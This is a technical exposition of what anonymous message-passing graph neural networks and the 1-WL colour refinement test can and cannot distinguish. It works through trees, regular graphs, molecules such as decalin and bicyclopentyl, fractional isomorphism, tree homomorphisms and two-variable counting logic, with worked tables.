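No node's eccentricity exceeds the diameter, so after diameter + 1 rounds the colour of every node in a tree determines the whole tree. This gives the usual condition that the depth must exceed the diameter, which is the right condition for a network that must give an output at each node.

At that depth, two nodes of a tree share a colour only if a symmetry of the tree maps one to the other. Nodes related in this way are therefore the only ones in a tree that anonymous networks cannot separate.

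A readout over all nodes needs less depth, since one informative node is enough. In tree A, which has a centre c with arms of length 1, 1 and 3, the eccentricities are as follows:

| Node of tree A | x | c, y | p, q, z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eccentricity | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rounds until its colour determines the tree | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The arms meet at the node labelled c, but the tree's centre, the node with the smallest eccentricity, is x. The last nodes need five rounds, which is the diameter plus one, while x needs three, the radius plus one. Any six-node graph with the same colour counts as tree A after round 3 must contain a node with x's colour, so it is tree A. In any tree the radius is half the diameter, rounded up, so comparing colour counts roughly halves the necessary depth.

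For a single tree $T$, we can reduce the number of rounds by one more. Let $r \ge 1$ be the radius of $T$, and suppose a graph $G$ with $n$ nodes has the same colour counts as $T$ after $r$ rounds.

1. The degrees agree after round 1, so $G$ has $n-1$ edges, like $T$.
2. If $G$ had a cycle, each of the three or more nodes on it would allow endless walks in two directions. Its universal cover would then have two branches that reach depth $r$. In $T$, a node with two such branches is the midpoint of a path with $2r$ edges. A centre of $T$ is within $r$ steps of both ends of that path, so it must itself be the midpoint. Hence $T$ has at most one node of this kind, and the colour counts would differ.
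3. A graph with $n$ nodes, $n-1$ edges and no cycle is a tree. Some node of $G$ has the same colour as a centre of $T$, so its surroundings up to distance $r$ contain $n$ nodes. That is all of $G$, and $G$ is isomorphic to $T$.

Trees A and B both have radius 2, and the test separated them in round 2. More generally, a network with $L$ layers that lose no information identifies every tree of diameter up to $2L$. Five layers are enough for diameter 10, where the usual condition would require eleven.

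### A path against a shorter path and a triangle

No general bound can be smaller than the radius. We can show this with a tree and a second graph that stay indistinguishable for as many rounds as possible. By Step 1 above, the second graph must have exactly $n-1$ edges, which excludes most graphs. If it isn't a tree, it must be disconnected, with at least one component that is a tree and at least one that contains a cycle. Pikhurko and Verbitsky use the simplest case, comparing a path of $n$ nodes with a graph made up of a path of $n-3$ nodes and a separate triangle.

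Every universal cover here is a root with at most two arms, which stop at the ends of the path but are infinite for the triangle. A node's colour after $t$ rounds is therefore equivalent to the lengths of its two arms, with any length above $t$ counted as $t$. For example, the second node of a seven-node path has arms of length 1 and 5, so its colour is (1, 1) after round 1, (1, 2) after round 2 and (1, 3) after round 3.

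For $n = 7$, the colours and their counts are:

| Round | Path of 7 | Path of 4 and triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × (0, 1), 5 × (1, 1) | 2 × (0, 1), 5 × (1, 1) |
| 2 | 2 × (0, 2), 2 × (1, 2), 3 × (2, 2) | 2 × (0, 2), 2 × (1, 2), 3 × (2, 2) |
| 3 | 2 × (0, 3), 2 × (1, 3), 2 × (2, 3), 1 × (3, 3) | 2 × (0, 3), 2 × (1, 2), 3 × (3, 3) |

In round 2 the three triangle nodes have the same colour as the three middle nodes of the long path. In round 3 the colours of the short path's inner nodes reflect both ends of that path, so the colour counts of the two graphs differ.

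With $n = 9$ the agreement lasts one round longer:

| Round | Path of 9 | Path of 6 and triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × (0, 1), 7 × (1, 1) | 2 × (0, 1), 7 × (1, 1) |
| 2 | 2 × (0, 2), 2 × (1, 2), 5 × (2, 2) | 2 × (0, 2), 2 × (1, 2), 5 × (2, 2) |
| 3 | 2 × (0, 3), 2 × (1, 3), 2 × (2, 3), 3 × (3, 3) | 2 × (0, 3), 2 × (1, 3), 2 × (2, 3), 3 × (3, 3) |
| 4 | 2 × (0, 4), 2 × (1, 4), 2 × (2, 4), 2 × (3, 4), 1 × (4, 4) | 2 × (0, 4), 2 × (1, 4), 2 × (2, 3), 3 × (4, 4) |

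The same counting gives the general rule. As long as $2t \le n-3$, no node of either path is within $t-1$ steps of both ends. Both graphs then have two nodes of each colour $(0, t), (1, t), \dots, (t-1, t)$, and the remaining $n-2t$ nodes have colour $(t, t)$. The condition first fails in round $\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor$, which is $(n-1)/2$ rounded down. In that round, the innermost nodes of the short path have a colour that does not occur in the long one.

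A path with an odd number of nodes has radius $(n-1)/2$, so it needs as many rounds as the radius bound allows. For $n = 1{,}001$, some non-isomorphic graph gets the same output as the path from every anonymous network with 499 layers, whatever the network's weights and width.

### Why published counts differ

Loukas writes that the 1-WL test requires $n$ iterations for trees, because some tree has diameter $n$. A path of $n$ nodes has diameter $n-1$, so $n$ is the smallest depth that exceeds it. After $n$ rounds, each node's colour alone determines the path. This depth suits a consensus readout, one of those Loukas analyses, which requires the right answer at all but a few nodes. Comparing colour counts needs only half as many rounds. Loukas also points out that the average tree has a much smaller diameter than a path, of order $\sqrt{n}$.

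Kiefer and McKay (2020), in *The Iteration Number of Colour Refinement*, give exactly $\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor$ rounds for a path. Their number refers to one graph on its own and counts the rounds until the colouring is stable. The results for a path are:

| Nodes in the path | 7 | 9 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every node's colour determines the path | 7 | 9 | 1,000 |
| A middle node's colour determines the path | 4 | 5 | 501 |
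| The test separates the path from its rival with a triangle | 3 | 4 | 499 |
| The colouring of the path alone is stable | 3 | 4 | 499 |

The last two rows agree for paths but not for all trees. In one counterexample, a node m has two neighbours, f and g. Two paths of two nodes each are also attached to f, and one path of two nodes and a leaf are attached to g. This tree has ten nodes and radius 3, so three rounds identify it. But after round 3, the far end of a two-node path at f still has the same colour as the far end of the one at g. Their colours first differ in round 4, because the other branch attached to f is a two-node path and the other one attached to g is a leaf.

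The guarantee based on the radius covers every case, but many pairs separate in fewer rounds. *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (Flora, Black and colleagues, 2026) compares two trees that each consist of three legs joined at a root. In an example with 25 nodes, the legs have 8, 8 and 8 edges in the first tree and 6, 6 and 12 in the second. The radii are 8 and 9, but the test separates the trees in round 4. By then, the colour of a node halfway along a leg of 6 records both the end of the leg and the fork at the root. No node in the first tree has such a colour, because its legs are too long. For pairs of this kind, the number of rounds still grows in proportion to the number of nodes, at about one round for every eight nodes.

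### Getting there in fewer rounds

Flora and colleagues separate their two trees in a single round by labelling every edge with its biharmonic distance, a number computed from the whole graph. If removing an edge splits a tree with $N$ nodes into parts of $k$ and $N-k$ nodes, the square of this distance is $k(N-k)/N$. The square is 12·13/25 = 6.24 for the edge that joins the leg of 12 to the root, while the largest in the other tree is 8·17/25 = 5.44. With these labels, the network is given more than the pattern of edges. Even so, Flora and colleagues construct some pairs of trees that need a number of rounds proportional to their size.

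Pikhurko and Verbitsky prove that the two-dimensional test, which colours pairs of nodes instead of single nodes, identifies every tree with $n$ nodes in fewer than $3 \log_2 n$ rounds, in the version of Cai and colleagues. For 1,000 nodes this is fewer than 30 rounds, against up to 500 for 1-WL, though each round of the two-dimensional test recolours a million pairs. The proof repeatedly picks a node whose removal leaves no branch with more than half of the remaining nodes, then continues in a branch that differs between the two graphs. Kiefer and de Mel (2025), in *A Classification of Long-Refinement Graphs for Colour Refinement*, report that tests of a suitable fixed dimension also need only on the order of $\log n$ rounds for planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges.

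### Enough layers, wrong weights

At these depths, some choice of weights separates the graphs, but a particular network's weights may not. For example, the summing network gave trees A and B equal totals after two layers.

Changing the weights to other positive numbers does not help. ReLU then has no effect, so the total after the second layer counts each node's first-layer value once multiplied by the weight for old values, and once per neighbour multiplied by the weight for neighbours. The first-layer value depends only on the node's degree, so the total depends only on the list of degrees, which is the same for both trees.

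Negative weights can break the tie. The first layer keeps its weights of 1 and 2, so nodes of degree 1, 2 and 3 hold 3, 5 and 7. The second layer uses 2 for a node's old value and −1 for its neighbours' sum. In tree A, for example, x gets 2·5 − (7 + 5) = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The totals are now 6 for tree A and 3 for tree B. Training has to find weights like these, which the theorem about trees does not guarantee.

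For a ReLU network of fixed size, suitable weights may not exist, as Khalife and Basu show using trees of depth two. Such trees have radius at most 2, so the 1-WL test identifies all of them within two rounds.

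## Regular graphs and other pairs that look the same

The 1-WL test identifies every tree because a tree's unfolding is finite. On a regular graph of degree 2 or more, every node has the same infinite unfolding, so the colours carry almost no information about the graph.

### Why regular graphs share an output

In a d-regular graph with n nodes, every node has d neighbours. All nodes start with colour 0. In round 1, each node's new colour depends on the same pair, its own 0 and d copies of 0 from its neighbours, so all nodes get the same new colour. No colour class has split, so the test stops.

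The vectors in a network behave the same way. If all nodes hold the vector $h^{(t-1)}$ before layer t, then after it they all hold

$$h^{(t)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}_t\Big(h^{(t-1)},\ \{\{\underbrace{\mathrm{MESSAGE}_t(h^{(t-1)}),\ \dots,\ \mathrm{MESSAGE}_t(h^{(t-1)})}_{d\ \text{copies}}\}\}\Big).$$

The only property of the graph in this formula is d. After the last layer the readout receives n copies of one vector, so the output depends only on the weights, n and d. All regular graphs with the same number of nodes and degree therefore get the same output, at any depth and width. Giving each node its degree as a starting feature does not help, because the degrees are all equal.

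Shorter versions of this result often leave out a condition. Loukas omits the degree, Jegelka omits both the degree and the size, and Sato gives both. The size matters only if the readout can count nodes, which a sum can do but a mean cannot. In round 1, the test distinguishes a regular graph from any graph that is not regular or has a different degree. The graphs it cannot tell apart from a regular graph are therefore exactly the other regular graphs of the same size and degree.

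### Two pairs with six nodes

The smallest examples have six nodes. One pair, the ring and the two separate triangles, has degree 2. Another pair, the triangular prism and the complete bipartite graph K₃,₃, has degree 3. The prism is two triangles a₁a₂a₃ and b₁b₂b₃ joined by the edges a₁b₁, a₂b₂ and a₃b₃. K₃,₃ has three nodes on each side, and each node is joined to all three nodes on the other side.

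In the summing network with weights 1 and 2, every node of the ring and the triangles goes from 1 to 5 to 25, so both graphs total 150 after two layers. Every node of the prism and K₃,₃ goes from 1 to 7 to 49, so both graphs total 294. Other weights change these numbers, but the two graphs in each pair always have the same total.

| Property | Ring of six | Two triangles | K₃,₃ | Prism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
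| Connected | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Triangles | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bipartite | yes | no | yes | no |
| Planar | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Diameter | 3 | infinite | 2 | 2 |
| Number of cycles | 1 | 2 | 15 | 14 |

A graph is bipartite if you can colour its nodes black and white so that every edge joins a black node to a white one. If the two graphs in a pair differ on a property in the table, no anonymous network can compute that property for all graphs. The triangles are disconnected, but the problem also occurs between connected graphs such as K₃,₃ and the prism, which have the same diameter.

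Replacing two edges turns each graph into its partner. In the prism, replacing a₁a₂ and b₁b₂ with a₁b₂ and a₂b₁ gives K₃,₃, with a₁, a₂ and b₃ on one side and a₃, b₁ and b₂ on the other. Each of the four nodes involved loses one neighbour and gains another, so every degree is still 3. The same swap turns the two separate triangles into the ring a₁a₃a₂b₁b₃b₂.

### How many graphs share one output

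The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists the number of 3-regular graphs, also called "trivalent" or "cubic" graphs. The first row of counts below comes from its entry *Number of unlabeled trivalent (or cubic) connected simple graphs with 2n nodes*, and the second from a companion entry.

| Nodes | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected 3-regular graphs | 2 | 5 | 19 | 85 | 4,060 | 510,489 | 7,319,447 |
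| All 3-regular graphs | 2 | 6 | 21 | 94 | 4,207 | 516,344 | 7,373,924 |

An anonymous network gives the same output for all 516,344 cubic (3-regular) graphs on 20 nodes. The connected ones alone form about 130 billion pairs that it cannot separate. According to OEIS, 703 of the connected graphs are bipartite (about one in 726) and 24,809 are planar (about one in 21), and the network cannot pick out either group. *Cubic graphs*, a census with data prepared by Gordon Royle, lists all 556,471 connected 3-regular graphs with up to 20 nodes. They come in nine sizes, so any anonymous network gives them at most nine different outputs.

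Some of these graphs represent real molecules. Fullerenes are cages of carbon atoms in which every atom has three neighbours and every face is a pentagon or a hexagon. According to *On correlation of hyperbolic volumes of fullerenes with their properties* (2020), there are 1,812 cages with 60 atoms. Only one of them, buckminsterfullerene, has no two adjacent pentagons, a feature that chemists associate with stability. A network that receives only the elements and the pattern of bonds must predict the same stability for all 1,812.

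Sato gives a pair of hydrocarbons with the formula C₂₀H₂₀. In decaprismane, the carbons form two rings of ten, one above the other, with each atom in the upper ring bonded to the one below it. In dodecahedrane, they form a dodecahedron with twelve pentagonal faces. Both carbon skeletons are 3-regular with 20 nodes.

### Regularity is not required

With hydrogens included, the graphs of decaprismane and dodecahedrane are no longer regular, since each carbon has four neighbours and each hydrogen has one. They are still indistinguishable, because both have 20 carbons, each next to three carbons and one hydrogen, and 20 hydrogens, each next to one carbon.

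Decalin (two six-rings sharing an edge) and bicyclopentyl (two five-rings joined by an edge), the C₁₀H₁₈ molecules that Chebnet can separate, are not regular even without hydrogens. In both, the test sorts the ten carbons into three colours:

| Colour | Number of nodes | Neighbours of colour A | Neighbours of colour B | Neighbours of colour C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (degree 3) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
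| B (degree 2, next to A) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C (the others) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Any two graphs with the same table are indistinguishable. The rows form a stable colouring of the two graphs taken together, so no round of the test can separate nodes in the same row. Each row contains the same number of nodes in both graphs, so the colour counts agree after every round. Conversely, if the test fails to separate two graphs, its stable colouring provides such a table. Mathematicians call such graphs fractionally isomorphic. For a regular graph, the table has a single row.

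*On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance* states this criterion with the neighbour counts alone. That is enough for connected graphs of equal size, because counting the edges between two classes from either side fixes the ratio of their sizes. In decalin, the number of edges between A and B is 2·2 counted from one side and 4·1 from the other. Disconnected graphs need the class sizes as well. For example, one graph might consist of a triangle and two complete graphs on four nodes, and another of a ring of seven nodes and one complete graph on four. Both have 11 nodes, and in both, each node is adjacent only to nodes of its own degree. The neighbour counts are the same, but the first graph has three nodes of degree 2 and the second has seven, so round 1 separates them.

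An edge swap also turns bicyclopentyl into decalin. Each five-ring of bicyclopentyl has one edge between two C nodes. Removing both of these edges and reconnecting their ends crosswise creates two six-rings that share the edge that joined the five-rings. Each of the four C nodes has exchanged one C neighbour for another, so the table stays the same. In general, if u and u′ share a stable colour and so do v and v′, replacing the edges uv and u′v′ with uv′ and u′v never changes the colour counts, as long as the new edges were not already there.

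The molecules differ in ways that matter for chemistry. *Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* (2024) points out that bicyclopentyl has a bridge, an edge whose removal disconnects the graph, while decalin has none. Balcilar and colleagues count the walks that return to their starting node after five steps. Decalin has no such walks because it is bipartite, so returning always takes an even number of steps. Bicyclopentyl has 20, since each of its two five-node rings can be walked from five starting nodes in two directions.

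Balcilar and colleagues also explain why a network cannot obtain this number. Let A be the adjacency matrix, the table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge. The diagonal of A⁵ counts the five-step walks that return to their starting node. Summing over neighbours multiplies A by a list of node values, so five layers starting from a list of ones can compute A(A(A(A(A·1)))), which counts all five-step walks from each node, wherever they end. The network never computes the matrix A⁵, so it has no access to the diagonal.

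### Properties that anonymous networks cannot decide

Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2020), in *Generalization and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks*, used such pairs to show that anonymous networks cannot decide several graph properties. They say that a network decides a property if it gives different outputs to any two graphs that differ in it, so one indistinguishable pair that differs in the property is enough to prove that no anonymous network decides it.

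Two separate rings of four and one ring of eight settle five properties at once. Both graphs have eight nodes of degree 2.

| Property | Two rings of four | Ring of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Girth (length of the shortest cycle) | 4 | 8 |
| Circumference (length of the longest cycle) | 4 | 8 |
| Diameter | infinite | 4 |
| Radius | infinite | 4 |
| Number of cycles | 2 | 1 |

The infinite values arise only because one graph is disconnected, but these networks cannot determine the diameter or radius of connected graphs either. The corners and edges of a cube form a 3-regular graph with eight nodes, and so does a ring of eight nodes with an extra edge between each opposite pair. The diameter and radius are both 3 in the cube and both 2 in the ring with the extra edges.

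The list also includes whether a graph has two cycles that share an edge. Garg and colleagues built a separate pair of graphs to prove this, but decalin and bicyclopentyl also prove it, because only decalin has such cycles.

The last item is the k-clique, a set of k nodes that are all neighbours of one another. In a (k−1)-regular graph, all the edges of a k-clique's nodes lie within the clique, so it forms a separate component. A connected (k−1)-regular graph with 2k nodes therefore contains no k-clique, yet it gets the same output as two separate k-cliques. For k = 4, the cube and two separate complete graphs on four nodes are one such pair.

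Some of these failures remain even when a network receives geometric information. DimeNet, a network for molecules, uses the distances between atoms and the angles between bonds. Garg and colleagues place two four-node rings on opposite faces of a cube and compare them with an eight-node ring that runs along the cube's edges through all its corners. All edges have the same length and all angles are right angles, so DimeNet cannot tell the two apart or decide any of the five properties in the table.

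Unique node identifiers let a network tell apart graphs that look the same to an anonymous one, but the network may still need many layers. Loukas (2019), in *What graph neural networks cannot learn*, proves that even with these identifiers, a network of width w needs depth of order at least n/(w log n) to compute the diameter of some graphs with n nodes. The diameter of these graphs does not grow with n, so the network needs this depth because its messages have limited width, not because they have far to travel.

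### Counting small patterns

Chemists often describe a molecule by the small groups of atoms it contains, so it matters which patterns a network can count. Chen and colleagues distinguish two ways of counting them. A subgraph count includes every copy of the pattern, even if further edges connect its nodes. An induced count includes only copies with no further edges between their nodes. A triangle contains three paths of three nodes as subgraphs but none as an induced subgraph, because an edge always joins the two ends of the path.

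They prove that no anonymous network can compute the induced count of any connected pattern with three or more nodes. The proof uses another edge swap. If the pattern P has two nodes, 1 and 2, that are not neighbours, the proof starts with two copies of P, where 1′ and 2′ are the matching nodes in the second copy.

- In the first graph, add the edges 1–2 and 1′–2′. Each copy now has one edge too many, and any other set of nodes of the same size is disconnected, so the graph has no induced copy of P.
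- In the second graph, add 1–2′ and 1′–2 instead. Both copies of P remain intact, so there are at least two induced copies.

The graphs differ by a swap between nodes of equal colour, so no anonymous network can tell them apart. If P is the path of three nodes, the first graph is the two triangles, which contain no induced copy of P, and the second is the ring of six, which contains six. If P is a clique, the proof starts from two separate copies of it and swaps an edge between them, which destroys both cliques.

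MPNNs can count some subgraphs, including stars, which consist of a centre with s leaves attached. A node of degree d is the centre of $\binom{d}{s}$ such stars, and summing over all nodes gives the total. For example, two triangles and a ring of six both contain six paths of three nodes, which are stars with two leaves. Chen and colleagues prove that MPNNs can count stars even when nodes and edges carry features.

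*On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance* lists every pattern whose subgraph count the test determines on graphs without features. Ignoring isolated nodes, these are the stars and the pair of edges that share no node. Two edges that do share a node form a star with two leaves, so a graph with m edges has $\binom{m}{2}$ minus the number of two-leaf stars such pairs. For the ring of six, this gives 15 − 6 = 9.

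If the task is only to detect whether a pattern occurs, just three more patterns become possible: a path of three nodes alongside one separate edge, two separate edges, or a separate path of three nodes. A path of four nodes cannot be detected, because the ring of six contains such paths and the two triangles do not.

Anonymous message-passing networks also cannot detect any pattern that contains a cycle, because they cannot tell apart regular graphs with the same number of nodes and the same degree. For example, the Petersen graph is a 3-regular graph with ten nodes whose shortest cycles have length 5, so four separate copies have 40 nodes and no ring of four. Ten complete graphs on four nodes also have 40 nodes of degree 3, but they contain many rings of four. The general proof uses the same construction, with complete graphs as large as the pattern and regular graphs whose cycles are all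 longer than any in the pattern.

Chen and colleagues also measured how well trained networks count triangles and stars with three leaves. They used two sets of random graphs, one of Erdős–Rényi graphs, where each possible edge is present with a fixed probability, and one of regular graphs. The table shows the squared error on test graphs divided by the variance of the true counts, for the best of five runs. A value of 0 is perfect, and a network that always predicts the average count would score 1.

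| Network | Triangles, Erdős–Rényi | 3-leaf stars, Erdős–Rényi | Triangles, regular | 3-leaf stars, regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.123 | 0.0002 | 0.470 | 0.0004 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.131 | below 0.0001 | 0.362 | below 0.0001 |
| GCN | 0.678 | 0.436 | 1.82 | 2.63 |

GIN and GraphSAGE, another common message-passing network, count stars almost perfectly and triangles badly, as the theory predicts. The errors for triangles are below 1 because a network can still use information correlated with the number of triangles. On regular graphs whose nodes start out alike, the only such information is the graph's size and degree. The theorems rule out exact counting on all graphs, but they do not determine the average error.

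GCN also failed to count stars. For regular graphs, this follows from how its layer scales the vectors it adds. At a node of degree d, the scaling factors add up to 1/(1+d) + d/(1+d) = 1. If all nodes start with the same vector, the degree cancels out, so GCN cannot use it, even though the degree determines the number of stars at a node.

### GraphCovers, a dataset of indistinguishable graphs

In *A Topological characterisation of Weisfeiler-Leman equivalence classes*, Jacob Bamberger uses covers to generate whole families of indistinguishable graphs, whereas swapping edges by hand yields one pair at a time. The method makes d copies of every node of a connected base graph. For each edge vw, it matches the copies of v one-to-one with the copies of w and joins each matched pair by an edge. Every graph made this way covers the base graph and has d nodes for each base node, so the test cannot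 separate any two of them.

The base graph needs at least two cycles, because the only connected covers of a ring are longer rings. With more cycles, the families grow quickly. If a base graph has one more edge than nodes and its nodes all get different stable colours, Bamberger's bounds guarantee at least 93 different connected covers with five copies of each node, and at least 9! = 362,880 with ten.

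Bamberger chose such a base graph with 9 nodes and 10 edges and took three of its connected covers with five copies of each node, so each cover has 45 nodes and 50 edges. The networks had to identify which of the three covers they were given. They trained for 400 epochs and were tested on the same three graphs, so they could succeed by memorising. Bamberger tested five architectures (GCN, Chebnet, GIN, GraphSAGE and an attention network), each with two message-passing layers of width 100, and tried each one with four kinds of starting features.

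| Starting feature | Accuracy of all five architectures |
|---|---|
| The number 1 at every node | 33% |
| The node's degree | 33% |
| A random number | 100% |
| A unique identifier | 100% |

With constant or degree features, every network gave the same answer for all three graphs, so it was right one time in three. The networks scored perfectly with random numbers and identifiers, so the cause was not a lack of capacity or a failure of training. More layers would not have helped, because the three graphs have equal colour counts in every round. Chebnet's advantage on some pairs disappears when the software sets the largest eigenvalue to 2 for every graph. Bamberger repeated the experiment with other covers and other numbers of copies and got the same result each time.

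## Deciding which graphs the test identifies

Decalin and bicyclopentyl get the same output from every anonymous network because the same table of class sizes and neighbour counts fits both molecules. *Color Refinement Distinguishes Connected Rooted Outerplanar Graphs* (Coste, Csikós and Viennot, 2026) lists three other conditions that each hold for exactly the pairs of graphs that the 1-WL test confuses. They concern the graphs' adjacency matrices, the number of ways to map trees into the graphs, and the sentences a restricted logic can express about them.

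### Matching nodes in fractions

Let $A$ and $B$ be the adjacency matrices of two graphs $G$ and $H$ with the same number of nodes. We can write a one-to-one pairing of their nodes as a matrix $X$ with a row for each node of $G$, a column for each node of $H$, a 1 wherever two nodes are paired, and 0s elsewhere. Every row and every column contains a single 1. The pairing is an isomorphism exactly when $AX = XB$.

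A fractional isomorphism satisfies this equation too, but $X$ can contain any non-negative numbers, as long as each row and each column adds up to 1. Such a matrix is called doubly stochastic. The entry $X_{vw}$ is the share of node $v$ that is mapped to node $w$. Dell and colleagues credit Tinhofer with the theorem that a fractional isomorphism exists exactly when the 1-WL test does not separate the graphs.

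For the six-ring and the two triangles, the 6 × 6 matrix $X$ with every entry equal to 1/6 satisfies $AX = XB$. The entry of $AX$ for nodes $v$ and $w$ is the sum of $X_{uw}$ over the two neighbours $u$ of $v$, which is 2 · 1/6 = 1/3. The entry of $XB$ is the sum of $X_{vu}$ over the two neighbours $u$ of $w$, which is also 1/3.

For any other pair of graphs the test confuses, the stable colouring gives the matrix. Its entry for two nodes is 1 divided by the size of their colour class if they share a colour, and 0 otherwise. In decalin and bicyclopentyl, class A has two carbons and class B has four. Suppose $v$ is in class A of one molecule and $w$ is in class B of the other. Two neighbours of $v$ are in class B, so the $(v, w)$ entry of $AX$ is 2 · 1/4. One neighbour of $w$ is in class A, so the $(v, w)$ entry of $XB$ is 1 · 1/2, the same number.

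Conversely, a fractional isomorphism forces the colours to agree. Say that $X$ links $v$ and $w$ if $X_{vw}$ is positive. Suppose that after some round $X$ links only nodes of the same colour. For each colour, the equation $AX = XB$ makes the number of neighbours of that colour at $v$ a weighted average of the numbers at the nodes linked to $v$, and the same holds in the other direction. A node with the largest count in either graph can therefore link only to nodes with the same count. Repeating the argument with the remaining nodes shows that linked nodes agree on every count, so they also get the same colour in the next round. Since every row and column of $X$ sums to 1, each colour occurs equally often in both graphs.

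Dell and colleagues prove that if $X$ may have negative entries, a solution exists whenever the two graphs have the same number of walks of every length. The test can separate some of these pairs, so the condition that $X$ has no negative entries is needed.

### Mapping trees into a graph

A homomorphism from a pattern to a graph sends each node of the pattern to a node of the graph so that neighbours go to neighbours. Different pattern nodes can go to the same node if they are not neighbours. Lovász proved that two graphs are isomorphic exactly when every pattern has the same number of homomorphisms into both. Dell and colleagues prove that the 1-WL test cannot separate two graphs exactly when every tree has the same number of homomorphisms into both.

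In both the six-ring and the two triangles, we can map the first node of a tree to any of six nodes. Each further node is adjacent to one already mapped, so it can go to either of the two neighbours of that node's image. A tree with $e$ edges therefore has $6 \cdot 2^e$ homomorphisms into either graph.

| Pattern | Into the six-ring | Into two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| One node | 6 | 6 |
| One edge | 12 | 12 |
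| Path of four nodes | 48 | 48 |
| Ring of four | 36 | 36 |
| Triangle | 0 | 12 |

The ring of four is not a tree, so its equal counts are a coincidence. The triangle gives the pair away.

The four-node path has 48 homomorphisms into the six-ring and 48 into the two triangles, yet anonymous networks cannot count it as a subgraph. A homomorphism can send several nodes of the path to the same node, whereas a subgraph copy needs four different nodes. Of the maps into the six-ring, 12 use four different nodes, while none of the maps into the triangles do.

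The test separates trees A and B in round 2. The path of four nodes has 36 homomorphisms to A and 38 to B. A network can compute these totals by starting every node at 1, updating each node's value three times to the sum of its neighbours' values, and then adding up the values of all the nodes.

Colours determine the counts because the number of homomorphisms that send the root of a tree to node $v$ depends only on the walks that start at $v$, which the colour of $v$ records. For the converse, which is harder to prove, Dell and colleagues write each tree's count as a sum over all possible unfoldings, where each term is the number of nodes with that unfolding times a number that does not depend on the graph. With enough trees, these equations determine how many nodes have each unfolding. For example, a star with $s$ leaves has $\sum_v d_v^s$ homomorphisms to the graph, and these sums for all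 $s$ determine the list of degrees. For graphs with $n$ nodes, trees of height at most $n-1$ are enough.

The theorem also means that colour refinement can decide in $O((n+m)\log n)$ steps whether two graphs have the same number of homomorphisms from every tree. Every known algorithm for counting the homomorphisms from even one given tree takes quadratic time.

### Sentences with two variables

The logic in question has formulas for "x equals y" and "x and y are neighbours", the words "and", "or" and "not", and counting quantifiers such as $\exists^{\ge 2} x$, which means "there are at least two nodes x such that". A formula may use only two variables, but it may use each of them repeatedly. Kiefer, Schweitzer and Selman (2015), in *Graphs Identified by Logics with Counting*, give the example

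$$\exists x\, \exists^{\ge 2} y\, \big(E(x,y) \wedge \exists^{\ge 5} x\, E(x,y)\big),$$

where $E(x,y)$ means that x and y are neighbours. The sentence is true of a graph if some node has at least two neighbours of degree at least 5. The inner quantifier uses x for a new node, and from there on the formula has no name for the first one.

Immerman and Lander proved that the 1-WL test separates two graphs exactly when some sentence of this logic is true of one and false of the other. For trees A and B, one such sentence is "some node of degree 2 has a neighbour of degree 2", which is true of tree A, where x and y are neighbours, and false of tree B. "There is a triangle" is true of the two triangles and false of the six-ring, but this logic can't express it because doing so requires referring to three nodes at once.

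A formula with $t$ nested quantifiers about one node can express the information in that node's colour after $t$ rounds. A sentence about the whole graph needs one more quantifier to count the nodes. For example, the test separates trees A and B in round 2, and the sentence for them nests three quantifiers. Kiefer and de Mel give the number of rounds and the number of nested quantifiers as equal, which leaves out the last quantifier.

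A network that produces an output at each node matches a weaker logic, which Grohe calls the guarded fragment. This fragment's quantifiers range only over the neighbours of a node already named, so its formulas cannot describe other components of the graph.

### One graph against all others, or only against its own kind

The test identifies a graph if it distinguishes that graph from every non-isomorphic graph. It distinguishes a class of graphs if it separates any two non-isomorphic members of the class, which is a weaker condition than identifying every graph in the class.

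Coste and colleagues use rings to show the difference between distinguishing a class of graphs and identifying a single graph. The test distinguishes the class of rings because rings of different lengths have different numbers of nodes. But it does not identify the six-ring, because it gives the same result for two separate triangles, which together are not a ring. It identifies the rings of three, four and five nodes because two rings need at least six nodes.

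*Canonical labeling of sparse random graphs* (Verbitsky and Zhukovskii, 2024) extends this to connected graphs with exactly one cycle, possibly with trees attached to it. If the test cannot distinguish such a graph from another, the other graph has several components, each with one cycle, and their cycle lengths add up to that of the original. The test therefore distinguishes any two non-isomorphic connected graphs with one cycle, but it identifies only some of these graphs.

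If every graph in a dataset is a connected molecule, it does no harm for the test to confuse one of them with a disconnected graph. Coste and colleagues look for classes in which the test distinguishes any two non-isomorphic graphs, even though it confuses some of them with graphs outside the class. They find one such class among planar graphs with a marked node.

### Checking a single graph

Arvind et al. and Kiefer et al. independently worked out in 2015 exactly which graphs the test identifies. Both start from the stable colouring, in which a node's colour determines how many neighbours it has in each colour class. If we rewire the edges inside one class, or between two, without changing these numbers, the test cannot tell the new graph from the original. It can therefore identify a graph only if every such rewiring produces an isomorphic graph.

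Few patterns pass. Inside a class, the edges must form one of the following:

- no edges, or all possible edges
- separate edges that cover every node once, or the complement of this pattern, which has an edge exactly where the original has none
- a ring of five

Arvind and colleagues note that the published theorem they rely on omitted the ring of five vertices. Between two classes, the possible patterns are no edges, all edges, separate stars with centres in one class and leaves in the other, or the complement of such stars.

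These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Decalin and bicyclopentyl meet all of them, and the two molecules differ only in how the permitted pieces fit together. The complete check of Kiefer and colleagues is:

1. Compute the stable colouring.
2. In each colour class, if more than half of the possible edges are present, replace the edges by their complement. Do the same between each pair of classes. Every node keeps its colour.
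3. Look at the components of the resulting graph. The test identifies the original graph if and only if each component is a tree or a bouquet, and no two bouquets are isomorphic with their colours.

A bouquet is a ring of five nodes, each the root of an identical coloured tree. The tree may be a single node, so a plain five-ring is a bouquet.

Step 2 loses no information, because nodes with equally many neighbours in a class also have equally many non-neighbours there. It also never increases the number of edges. A five-ring does not prevent the test from identifying a graph, because it cannot split into two shorter rings. Two identical bouquets do, because their rings could merge into a ring of ten.

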